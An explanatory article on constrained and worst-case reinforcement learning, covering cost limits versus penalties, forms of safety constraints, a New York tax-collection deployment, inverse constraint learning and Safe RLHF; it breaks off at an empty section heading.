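# Constrained and worst-case reinforcement learning

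## Rewards, costs and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high total reward. The usual goal is a high average total, but an agent can achieve this and still occasionally do something disastrous, because many good results can outweigh a rare bad one. In constrained reinforcement learning, people specify what counts as harm and how much of it they will accept, and the agent seeks reward within those limits. In worst-case reinforcement learning, they judge the agent by how it performs when things go badly, whether through bad luck or because the environment is more dangerous than anyone had estimated. Both approaches belong to safe reinforcement learning, which García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*,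 define as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters, during learning, afterwards, or both.

### The decision problem

The standard mathematical model here is the Markov decision process. It has a set S of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set A of actions. At each time step, the agent observes the current state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), which is a single number, and moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The designer therefore has to include enough information in the state for this assumption to hold. A wheeled robot's state, for example, needs to include its speed as well as its position.

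A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The simplest policies fix one action per state. Others draw the action at random or base it on everything that has happened so far. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) notes that a random policy is awkward to explain in settings such as hospitals, where a random-number generator would partly decide the treatment, and that a history-dependent policy needs a record of that history. Both kinds are nonetheless useful in problems with constraints or worst cases.

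One run from start to finish is an episode, and its total reward is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Setting γ = 1 removes discounting, which causes no trouble when every episode ends. Grand-Clément notes that the running time of most algorithms for these problems grows with 1/(1 − γ), so planning further ahead takes more computation.

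The return varies from episode to episode even under a fixed policy, because the transitions are random. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, R(π) = E[G], where E is the average over all random outcomes that could occur while the agent follows π. García and Fernández call this criterion risk-neutral because it depends only on the mean of the returns, not on their variance or the rest of their distribution.

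### Three routes and a fall

A small example shows what the averaging leaves out. A robot must make one trip by a ledge, a corridor or a detour. The ledge offers the highest reward but is the most dangerous, and a fall ends the trip with reward 0. The table gives the best estimate of each route's fall probability and the range of values that are plausible given the evidence.

| Route | Reward for a safe trip | Fall probability | Plausible range | Expected return |
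|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 9.5 |
| Corridor | 8 | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.02 | 7.92 |
| Detour | 5 | 0 | none | 5 |

The last column is the chance of a safe trip times its reward, so 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 for the ledge. Ordinary training picks the ledge, and the robot then falls on 5% of its trips. Over twenty trips, the chance of at least one fall is 64%. The ledge is still the correct choice for the problem as posed, because a fall loses only that trip's reward. It would have a higher expected reward than the corridor until its fall probability passed 20.8%.

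Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives a medical example with the same structure, in which an aggressive treatment plan has the best outcome for most patients but harms a minority. A doctor might well prefer a gentler plan with slightly worse results for the majority, but a method that maximises the average outcome would choose the aggressive plan if its average were higher.

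An obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot falls. With a penalty of 20, twice the reward for a safe trip along the ledge, the robot still chooses the ledge, which averages 8.5 against 7.72 for the corridor. With a penalty of 300, the corridor averages only 4.92, and the robot takes the detour. These averages are easy to calculate in advance for three routes, but in a realistic problem the designer learns what failure rate a penalty produces only after training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei make this one of their two objections to fixed penalties in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe, too severe a one may stop it learning anything, and the designer cannot work back from a safety requirement to the right number. Their other objection is that a penalty which produces safe behaviour by the end of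 training does not guarantee it during training.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object on different grounds. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate to include a penalty for an explosion in the same number when human lives are at stake.

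### Keeping cost apart from reward

The alternative is to record harm on a separate account. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds two things to the ordinary model: one or more cost functions c₁, …, cₘ, each giving a number cᵢ(s, a) for every state and action, and a limit dᵢ for each cost. The expected cost of a policy has the same form as its expected return, with costs in place of rewards:

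Cᵢ(π) = E[cᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γcᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²cᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …]

The problem is then to

maximise R(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

A policy is feasible if it meets all the limits, and the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest expected return. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace this formulation to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. They also state the assumption that at least one feasible policy exists. If the robot could choose only between the ledge and the corridor and its owner demanded no falls at all, the problem would have no solution.

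The example has one cost, which is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is 0.05 for always taking the ledge, 0.01 for the corridor and 0 for the detour. These are also the failure rates. Geibel and Wysotzki prove that the two are equal when the dangerous event ends the episode and carries a cost of 1, and costs are not discounted. The total cost of any episode is then either 1 or 0, so its average is the probability that it equals 1.

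Both conditions matter. If the robot could get up after a fall and fall again, the expected cost would be the average number of falls per trip, which can exceed the probability of falling at all. With discounting, later falls would count for less. At γ = 0.99, a fall at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a fall, so a limit of 0.01 on discounted cost can permit a failure rate well above 1%.

Replacing fines with limits changes what people have to decide. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for safe learning, came with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay is high enough and the fine stays fixed, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it. A trade-off between speed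 and safety remains, and anyone who accepts one fall in a hundred trips has implicitly weighed falls against speed. But engineers and regulators know how to argue about an accident rate, while it is hard to see how they would argue about a fine in units of reward.

### Chance and ignorance

Even if the figure of 0.05 for the ledge is exactly right, the robot may or may not fall on its next trip, and no amount of testing will let its owner predict which. García and Fernández call this randomness inherent uncertainty, and it remains even when the environment is fully known. But 0.05 is also an estimate, and the true probability may be higher or lower. This is parameter uncertainty. Many authors call the first kind "aleatoric" and the second "epistemic". Rigter notes that gathering more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

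Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, illustrate both kinds of uncertainty with a car. If the car is accelerated repeatedly with the same force, its final speed will vary by chance, because of small effects too complicated to determine. Its mass, by contrast, is fixed but may be known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, and a better weighing will narrow that range. They argue that attaching probabilities to the values in the range is unjustified without information about how likely each is. Where such information exists, Bayesian methods can treat the unknown mass as a probability distribution.

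A Markov decision process usually involves both kinds of uncertainty, because the transition probabilities are themselves unknown. This happens whenever they are estimated from a finite record of past transitions. The natural procedure is to take the observed frequencies as the nominal model, the single best estimate of how the environment behaves, and compute the best policy for it. Grand-Clément warns that a policy that does well under the estimated probabilities may not do well under others, even ones close to them.

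The ranges in the table are about what a modest testing programme would produce. Three falls in 60 trial trips along the ledge give an estimate of 0.05 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.14. To get a range as narrow as the corridor's, the owner would need something like ten falls in 1,000 trips. Rare events take many trials to measure, so the failures that matter most tend to have the least certain probabilities.

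The ranges in this example don't change which route ordinary training prefers. Even at a fall probability of 0.15, the ledge averages 8.5, which is more than the corridor averages at its safest. The ranges matter a lot to the person who has to retrieve the robot, because the ledge could lead to anywhere from two to fifteen falls per hundred trips. They also affect whether the ledge meets a constraint. With a limit of 0.1, the ledge is feasible at the best estimate but infeasible at the upper end of the range.

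More testing would settle that last question but would not prevent any falls on later trips. The robot has to take another route to prevent those. A method that guards against one kind of uncertainty may do nothing about the other, so there are two types of worst-case methods. One evaluates a policy by the worst outcome that chance can produce. The other evaluates it by its expected return under the worst model in an uncertainty set, which is a collection of plausible environments.

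### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández surveyed the field in 2015, found no established way to classify its methods, and proposed sorting them by what they alter. Methods in the first group change the objective. This group includes both versions of the worst-case criterion, the constrained criterion, a few measures from finance, and risk-sensitive criteria, which trade expected return against a measure of risk such as the variance of the return.

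The second group of methods changes not the objective but exploration, in which the agent tries actions to learn their effects. Some of these methods use a measure of risk to guide the agent's choices. The others use external knowledge, which comes from outside the agent's own interaction with its environment. The agent can start from a teacher's examples, derive a whole policy from a set of demonstrations, or receive a teacher's advice during learning.

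The case for external knowledge is that an agent exploring at random has to visit a dangerous state before it can mark the state as dangerous, and a helicopter that crashes in the process cannot try again. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments an agent cannot completely avoid such states without some external knowledge. They point to the winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, which began its search from neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies. However, the competition scored agents on their performance after learning, so the win is only indirect evidence about safety during learning.

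The line between the groups was never sharp. García and Fernández conceded that the constrained criterion could have gone in the second group, because the agent still maximises expected return. They put it in the first because they considered adding constraints a large enough change to the objective. They also had reservations about the criterion, writing that a good threshold is hard to choose and that the methods of the time did not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

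Kushwaha and colleagues report that constraints have nevertheless since become the prevalent formalism. Ray and colleagues had argued for making them the standard, reasoning that what the agent should achieve ought to be specified separately from what it must not do. They also addressed the main criticism, which is that somebody has to write the cost function, and an error in it can make the agent unsafe just as an error in the reward can. They answered that people could learn cost functions from human data, using the techniques already used for rewards.

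That answer combines the two halves of the 2015 classification, because outside knowledge enters the problem as a constraint. Recent work takes this approach. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers an initially unknown cost function and limit from human preferences. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) starts from recordings of experts who respected constraints that the learner cannot observe, and aims for safe behaviour even in states that the recordings do not cover. The safety chapter of a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents CMDPs alongside shields, which are components that block or replace unsafe actions while the agent runs.

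Researchers agree on the general form but not on what a constraint should look like. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) find in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that researchers represent constraints in many ways and have done little to work out how these representations relate.

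## Writing outside knowledge as a constraint

People usually start with a rule in ordinary language, such as "the robot must not fall", rather than a cost function. Before a training procedure can use the rule, they must decide what counts as dangerous, how to score it, which quantity to limit and where to set the limit. Two people who agree on the rule can make these decisions differently and end up with robots that behave quite differently.

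### From a rule to a cost

Outside knowledge can come from a data sheet that gives the angle at which the robot tips over, a law that forbids it to use a public footpath, or an operator who knows that the ledge ices over in the morning. It can also come from hazard analysis, a standard engineering practice that works back from each kind of harm to the circumstances that lead to it. Ray and colleagues take this practice as their model. They note that in systems safety, reducing harm means in practice keeping the system away from hazards, which a constraint can express directly.

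The designer then marks certain states or actions as unsafe, and can mark either the harm or the hazard. For the robot, the harm is a fall and the hazard might be a wheel within 20 cm of the edge. Suppose the robot gets that close on half of its ledge trips and falls on a tenth of those. Marking the hazard then gives the agent ten times as many events to learn from as marking the fall would, and most of them do no damage. But it also counts a lot of harmless driving as unsafe, and it depends on someone's guess that 20 cm is the right distance.

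The state has to contain enough information to show whether a rule applies. For example, a rule that closes the ledge for an hour after rain needs a state that includes the time since it last rained.

The simplest cost is 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, which is the default in Safety Gym. A graded cost, such as the height of a fall, keeps more information, but the designer has to decide how much worse a high fall is than a low one. With several rules, the designer also has to decide whether each gets its own limit. Safety Gym provides a separate cost for each kind of hazard, including fragile vases and moving obstacles, but Ray and colleagues combined them into a single cost for their experiments. Under a single limit, an agent can hit more moving obstacles if it breaks fewer vases, which is acceptable in a benchmark but would not be if one of the obstacles were a person.

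### Five ways to write "do not fall"

Let cₜ be the cost at step t, equal to 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot's owner will accept falls on 2% of trips where the form of the constraint permits some falls.

| Form | "Do not fall" as a constraint | Best policy in the example | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[c₀ + c₁ + …] ≤ 0.02 | Ledge on a quarter of trips, corridor on the rest | 8.3 |
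| Probability of failure | P(a fall at any step) ≤ 0.02 | The same mixture | 8.3 |
| Highest cost in an episode | max cₜ ≤ 0 in every possible episode | Detour | 5 |
| Condition on every state | cₜ ≤ 0 at every step, with probability 1 | Detour | 5 |
| Temporal-logic formula | "Always not fallen", true in every episode | Detour | 5 |

The first two forms give the same result because a fall ends the trip. The robot picks between ledge and corridor at random, and its failure rate is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. The other three give the same result because they all rule out any chance of a fall. The forms give different results when an episode can contain many unsafe steps, or when some unsafe events are worse than others.

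A limit on an expected total allows good episodes to offset bad ones. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and limited the expected number of unsafe steps to 25 per episode. A policy with no unsafe steps in 90% of episodes and 250 in the remaining 10% averages exactly 25, so it is feasible. So is a policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode. The constraint does not distinguish between them, although the share of episodes with any unsafe step is 10% for the first and 100% for the second.

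A limit on expected total cost is nevertheless the most common form. Wachi and colleagues list representative methods for seven forms of constraint, and nearly half of the entries use an expected total. One reason they give is that expected cost has the same structure as expected return, so adding a multiple of the cost to the return produces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. This makes the form convenient to compute with, but it does not show that an average is the right quantity to limit.

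A limit on the probability of failure is closer to what most people mean by a safety requirement. However, it covers only whether an episode contains an unsafe step, so once the agent has taken one, further unsafe steps make no difference and the constraint gives it no reason to hurry back to safety. Wachi and colleagues also call this form quite challenging to solve directly, and report that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation uses the inequality

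P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps],

which holds because every failed episode contains at least one unsafe step. A limit of 0.01 on the expected number therefore guarantees a failure rate of at most 1%. It can be much stricter than anyone intended. If each failed episode contains 250 unsafe steps, the limit permits only one failure in 25,000 episodes. A limit of 25, by contrast, guarantees nothing about the failure rate, since no probability exceeds 1.

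Other forms cap the total cost of individual episodes. Wachi and colleagues include one that requires every episode to stay under the cap, which suits a budget such as battery charge. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) consider a softer version that limits the average overshoot. With a cap of 25, the steady policy never overshoots, while the erratic one overshoots by 225 steps in a tenth of its episodes, an average of 22.5 steps per episode.

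A peak constraint limits the highest cost in an episode, which is useful when the severity of a single violation matters. If the cost is the height of each drop, twenty drops of 1 cm have the same total as one drop of 20 cm, but a peak limit of 5 cm permits the first and excludes the second. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this form because a single large violation can be catastrophic however small the total is. However, a peak constraint permits any number of small violations, and it needs a graded cost and some way to predict which states the agent might reach. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also prove, using only two states, that a problem with a peak constraint can have a duality gap, meaning that the value found by optimising a penalty weight on cost differs from the true constrained optimum. The usual methods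 for expected totals rely on this gap being zero.

A condition on every state suits rules that apply from moment to moment, and its threshold can change over time, as a speed limit does during a drive. A fall is a poor choice of cost here because it registers too late to be prevented. The designer needs a quantity that gives warning, such as distance from the edge, and needs to know how each action will change it. In return, this form tends to come with stronger guarantees. In Wachi and colleagues' list, seven of the eight entries for a fixed condition on every step guarantee safety during training, compared with only one of the 17 methods that learn by interacting with the environment under a limit on expected total cost. A weaker version limits the expected cost of each step, but small allowances add up. A limit of 0.001 per step permits a failure rate of up to 10% over 100 steps.

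A temporal-logic formula is a statement about a whole run that is either true or false of it. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use a logic with the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"), each with a time window. If h is the robot's distance from the edge in metres, then

G[0, 600] (h ≥ 0.2)

means that the robot stays at least 20 cm from the edge for the first 600 seconds. With U, the owner can require the robot to keep off the ledge until someone has fitted a rail. Placing F inside G gives a rule that at every moment the robot will reach a charger within the next half hour. Such orderings and deadlines are awkward to write as a sum of costs.

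The designer must still specify how often the formula has to be true. Yüksel and colleagues require it to be true in every episode, including those during training, and enforce this with a component that corrects the agent's actions. The guarantee requires a lot of knowledge about the physics. They assume that the agent can move in any direction up to a known top speed, that disturbances stay below a known size, and that any moving target, such as a charger on a vehicle, also has a known top speed.

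Constraints can express requirements other than limits on harm. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) treat the goal as a list of measurements whose averages must fall inside a target set. In their test problem, an agent must keep its probability of hitting a rock below a limit and spread its visits almost evenly over a grid.

### Choosing the limit

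None of these forms determines the constraint's limit. The law sometimes sets it, usually at zero. Otherwise somebody has to choose it, and Safety Gym explicitly leaves that choice to the human designer. The limit of 25 in its experiments was a benchmark setting, not a judgment about how much harm is acceptable.

Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. This is a reason to expect that a sensible limit exists, but the argument fits some costs better than others. A robot that stays two metres from the edge is probably no safer than one a metre and a half away. But one fall in 200 trips is plainly better than one in 100, and there is no obvious point at which fewer falls stop being an improvement.

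It is also easy to set a limit too loosely, because the agent gains nothing by staying below it. The corridor has a failure rate of 1%. If the owner sets the limit at 2% to leave some room, the robot will take the ledge on every fourth trip.

Training at several limits shows how much each one reduces the average return. Tightening the limit from 2% to 1% lowers the average return from 8.3 to 7.9. A limit of 0.5% requires taking the detour on half of all trips, which lowers the average to 6.5. The owner can use these figures to decide whether the last half a percentage point is worth the lower return.

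### Why a price on falls is not a limit

Suppose the owner sets no limit and instead subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the robot's reward for each fall. The ledge is then worth 9.5 − 0.05λ, the corridor 7.92 − 0.01λ and the detour 5. The ledge and the corridor are equal at λ = 1.58/0.04 = 39.5, and the corridor and the detour at λ = 2.92/0.01 = 292. Below 39.5 the robot takes the ledge and falls on 5% of trips, between 39.5 and 292 it takes the corridor and falls on 1%, and above 292 it takes the detour. At exactly 39.5, every mixture of ledge and corridor is worth the same, including the one that falls on 2% of trips, so no penalty makes that mixture the only best choice.

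Similar jumps occur in larger problems. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) varied the penalty for a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for running in a circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot maximised its reward but incurred very high constraint costs. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

A tie can also leave the only acceptable behaviour indistinguishable from the others. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From either region it can only stay or return to base, so it must pass through the base to reach the other region. The solution is to toss a fair coin at every step, which gives a third of the time to each place.

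One could replace the two requirements with rewards of 1 for each step at the base and w for each step in either region. If w is below 1, the agent does best by returning to base every other step, so it spends half its time in the regions instead of the required two-thirds. If w is above 1, it does best by staying in one region permanently. If w equals 1, every policy earns the same, so training does not favor the right one. Giving the regions different weights only makes the agent neglect the one with the lower weight.

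Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties in deep learning generally. In one experiment, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the penalty during training reached 70% with 15 of the 20 settings on the same grid, and classified 84% of examples correctly, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a penalty that worked. They object to the computation the search takes, because each attempt is a full training run, and in another experiment it took seven runs to meet a target.

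Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make it easier to hold designers accountable than penalties do. A limit is a public claim that people can check, and raising it visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They support this argument with hypothetical cases, such as a language model that gives a few unsafe responses in exchange for being slightly more helpful.

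Jiang and colleagues avoid these faults by adding the running cost to the state and penalising only the episodes that go over the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty always produces a feasible policy. In their example, the safe path has reward 3 and cost 3, the unsafe paths have reward 8 and cost 5, and the limit is 4. An ordinary penalty weight has to exceed 2.5 before the safe path scores higher, because it also applies to the safe path, whereas a weight on violations alone has to exceed only 1. But the guarantee doesn't cover reward. As the penalty grows, the agent avoids going over the limit in any episode, which is stricter than keeping the average below it.

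Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a fixed penalty is often the better choice for a preference with no clear threshold. If the owner just wants the robot to use less electricity, a penalty per kilowatt-hour expresses that well, whereas a hard limit would be arbitrary.

### Legal rules and staff hours in a tax office

New York State's tax department used constrained reinforcement learning to collect overdue taxes. The department collects over $1 billion in overdue tax a year, according to INFORMS's *2011 Edelman Finalist Tax Collection Optimization for the State of New York*. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes the system, which IBM built with the department. About 200 features describe each taxpayer's case, and the actions include letters, phone calls, warrants and levies (seizures of a debtor's assets).

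The department's own staff wrote the legal knowledge as about 300 rules. One rule forbids a levy unless the taxpayer has at least one perfected warrant, meaning one that has completed the required legal steps. Another forbids letters to an address known to be invalid. Software applies the rules to each case to determine which actions are permitted, and the optimiser chooses only among those. The constraint applies in every state, with no cost function to tune and no violations allowed. It holds by construction if the rules and case records are correct.

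Abe and colleagues expressed staff time as a set of numerical limits. The call centre, for example, had 225 hours a day, and a phone call took 0.14 hours on average, compared with 0.625 for a field visit. A standard CMDP would limit the expected total over the whole course of a case, but an office cannot use Tuesday's hours on Monday. The researchers therefore limited the resources used across all current cases at any one time, assuming that the mix of cases stays fairly stable. This simplification turned each round of allocation into a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

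The agent still had to plan ahead within these limits, because a warrant is valuable mainly for the levy it makes possible. In one set of results, the system recommended 5,103 warrants for a group of debtors who had no warrant yet but had a known source of funds, which is one of the conditions for a levy.

The system went live in December 2009. Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011), in a follow-up with the same title, report that revenue rose by $83 million, or 8%, from 2009 to 2010 with the same resources. Warrants fell by 9% and levies by 3%, so 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these measures. The figures come from the system's builders and compare one year with the next, without a control group. Revenue normally grew by 2 to 4% a year, so roughly $40 million to $60 million of the increase could be due to the system and anything else that changed in 2010. The case is good evidence that an organisation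 can run a learning system within hundreds of legal rules, but weaker evidence of how much revenue the learning added.

### Do constraints only move the alignment problem?

Ray and colleagues argue for separating safety from reward partly because penalties are awkward, and partly because they expect prohibitions to remain useful when the task changes. A reward for assembling one product is little help with another, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. They conjecture that dividing instructions into dos and don'ts makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and makes agents meet them more reliably.

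The three routes show one advantage of the separation. Suppose the owner sets a penalty of 50 per fall, so that the robot takes the corridor, and then doubles the reward for every safe trip. The ledge is now worth 19 − 2.5 = 16.5 and the corridor 15.84 − 0.5 = 15.34. The robot switches to the ledge and its failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, although the penalty for a fall is the same. With a 2% limit on the failure rate instead of a penalty, doubling the reward does not change the robot's behaviour.

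The claim about transfer has less support. Ray and colleagues left to future work the experiment of moving an agent to a new task under the same safety requirements. They noted that transfer might fail because an agent can forget its safe behaviour while learning a new objective. Some prohibitions also depend on the task, such as a constraint against cutting people, which suits a warehouse robot but not a surgical one.

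The objection is that constraints only move the alignment problem (getting an agent to behave as its user intends) from the reward to the cost function, where a mistake can be just as dangerous. Suppose the robot's fall sensor works in the corridor but not on the ledge. The ledge then has a recorded cost of zero and the highest reward, so the robot takes it on every trip and falls on 5% of them, while the owner has no record of any falls. In a milder example, Safety Gym's easier navigation tasks include a vase that the agent can hit at no cost.

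The objection is right that constraints do not remove the need for a correct specification. How much they help depends on how much of the danger people can write down. In *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, an issue of an AI alignment newsletter, Rohin Shah argues that people can probably specify the safety constraints for traffic lights formally, but cannot formally specify what they want from advanced AI. The tax office falls somewhere between. Checking for a warrant before a levy is a yes-or-no test. But *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* describes a departmental mission that also calls for actions commensurate with each debtor's situation, and it is much harder to write a test for whether a levy is proportionate for a particular family.

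Ray and colleagues reply that people can learn cost functions from human data. This answers the objection that constraints compete with work on alignment, but it does not show that the learned cost will be correct. The better defence is that keeping cost separate from reward makes mistakes easier to trace. If no falls were recorded but the robot is lying at the foot of the ledge, the recorded cost is wrong. If the owner had used a single reward that included a penalty for falls, the same wreck could also have meant that the penalty was too small.

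## Learning a constraint from demonstrations and human judgements

People often recognise unsafe behaviour without being able to write down the rule it breaks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway, where the right gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. Experienced drivers judge the gap well, but few could express it as a formula. An algorithm can instead infer the constraint from recordings of expert behaviour or from people's judgements about examples.

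### Inferring what an expert avoids

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint that explains why an expert gave up reward. If a skilled operator keeps sending the robot down the corridor although the ledge has a higher expected return, the operator probably regards the ledge as off limits. This inference requires the reward to be known, because an operator who earned more reward for corridor trips would produce the same recordings. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this assumption to distinguish the approach from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward of an expert who faces no constraints.

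The algorithm finds the best route under the constraints inferred so far. If that route goes somewhere the expert never does, the algorithm marks a place on the route as forbidden and plans again. It stops when its behaviour matches the expert's.

To choose what to forbid, the algorithm needs a model of how experts behave. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the states and actions of one run, and let F be the set of forbidden states and actions. The usual assumption is

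P(τ | F) = e^r(τ) / Z(F) if τ avoids everything in F, and 0 otherwise,

where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z(F) is the sum of e^r(τ) over all trajectories that avoid F. This describes an expert who usually picks the best permitted trajectory but sometimes settles for a slightly worse one. The likelihood of several recordings is the product of their probabilities. As long as F contains nothing the expert did, F affects the likelihood only through Z(F), so the most likely F is the one that makes Z(F) smallest. In practice, this means forbidding high-reward trajectories that the expert never took. Liu and colleagues describe a greedy algorithm that adds one state at a time, with a charge for the size of F.

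The three routes give a small example of inference. Suppose the operator takes the corridor on all ten trips. Falls are random, so each route's expected return (9.5, 7.92 or 5) replaces r(τ).

| Forbidden routes | Chance of choosing the corridor | Likelihood of ten corridor trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.169 | 0.00000002 |
| Ledge | 0.949 | 0.59 |
| Ledge and detour | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the ledge raises the log-likelihood by 17.2, and also forbidding the detour adds only 0.5. With a penalty of 1 for each forbidden route, the algorithm forbids the ledge but not the detour.

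That result depends on how consistently the expert is assumed to pursue reward. Dividing all the returns by ten models a much less consistent expert. Forbidding the ledge then adds 5.1, and forbidding the detour adds another 5.6, so the algorithm forbids both.

Even with the right model of the expert, ten corridor trips fit many different rules. The operator may be avoiding all ledges, this particular ledge, ledges on icy mornings, or any route with a failure rate above 1%. All of these rules are consistent with the recorded trips, but they differ on which other trips they allow. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason, and note that forbidding everything the expert did not visit is always a trivial solution. The penalty on the size of the forbidden set excludes that solution, but it can also leave dangerous places open. An expert with no reason to take the detour provides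 no evidence about whether it is safe, so the algorithm would leave it open even if there were a pit halfway along, and a robot with a different task might drive into the pit.

A ban also cannot represent an expert who tolerates some risk. An operator who accepts falls on 2% of trips would take the ledge on every fourth trip, but a single ledge trip in the recordings gives a ban on the ledge a likelihood of zero. To recover this operator's rule, the algorithm has to infer a cost with a limit on its average.

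One way to handle the ambiguity is to keep several candidate constraints. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) learn a probability distribution over constraints rather than a single best guess, which would let a cautious designer avoid anything that a plausible candidate forbids. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) define the full set of constraints that fit the expert's behaviour and choose where to gather data so that inference needs fewer samples.

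A continuous state space has too many states to list, so a neural network estimates the probability that each action is permitted. Training lowers this probability where the agent's current policy goes and raises it where the expert went. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that the policy and the expert often visit the same states, and the conflicting updates can make the network classify safe states as forbidden.

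A penalty on the places the expert avoids would also fit the same recordings. Liu, Xu and colleagues note that a learned penalty, like the fixed penalty on falls, can stop deterring the agent when the rewards change, whereas a learned ban still applies. It is better to learn a ban if the expert avoided those places because they were dangerous, but a penalty is better if the expert merely disliked them.

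### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task well. Comparing two attempts is often easier, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, relies on such comparisons. People choose the better of two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

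Annotators who give a single overall preference between responses have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately. Annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

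Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings. For two responses y and y′, the cost model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of comparisons:

P(y is more harmful than y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(y) − C(y′)))

Only the difference in cost appears here, so adding 5 to every cost would change nothing. But a limit needs an absolute level, so Dai and colleagues added training terms that push C above 0 for responses labelled harmful and below 0 for the others.

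Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost over prompts and responses instead. They trained the language model with a Lagrange multiplier, which is an adjustable weight on the cost. A limit on an average allows low-cost responses to offset a very harmful one.

Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round, they also wrote "red-team" prompts to draw out harmful responses. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and both human judges and GPT-4 rated the final model as more helpful than the original. A comparison with fixed penalties supports using a limit instead. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The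 extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate ones improved both by less than Safe RLHF did.

### Successors to Safe RLHF

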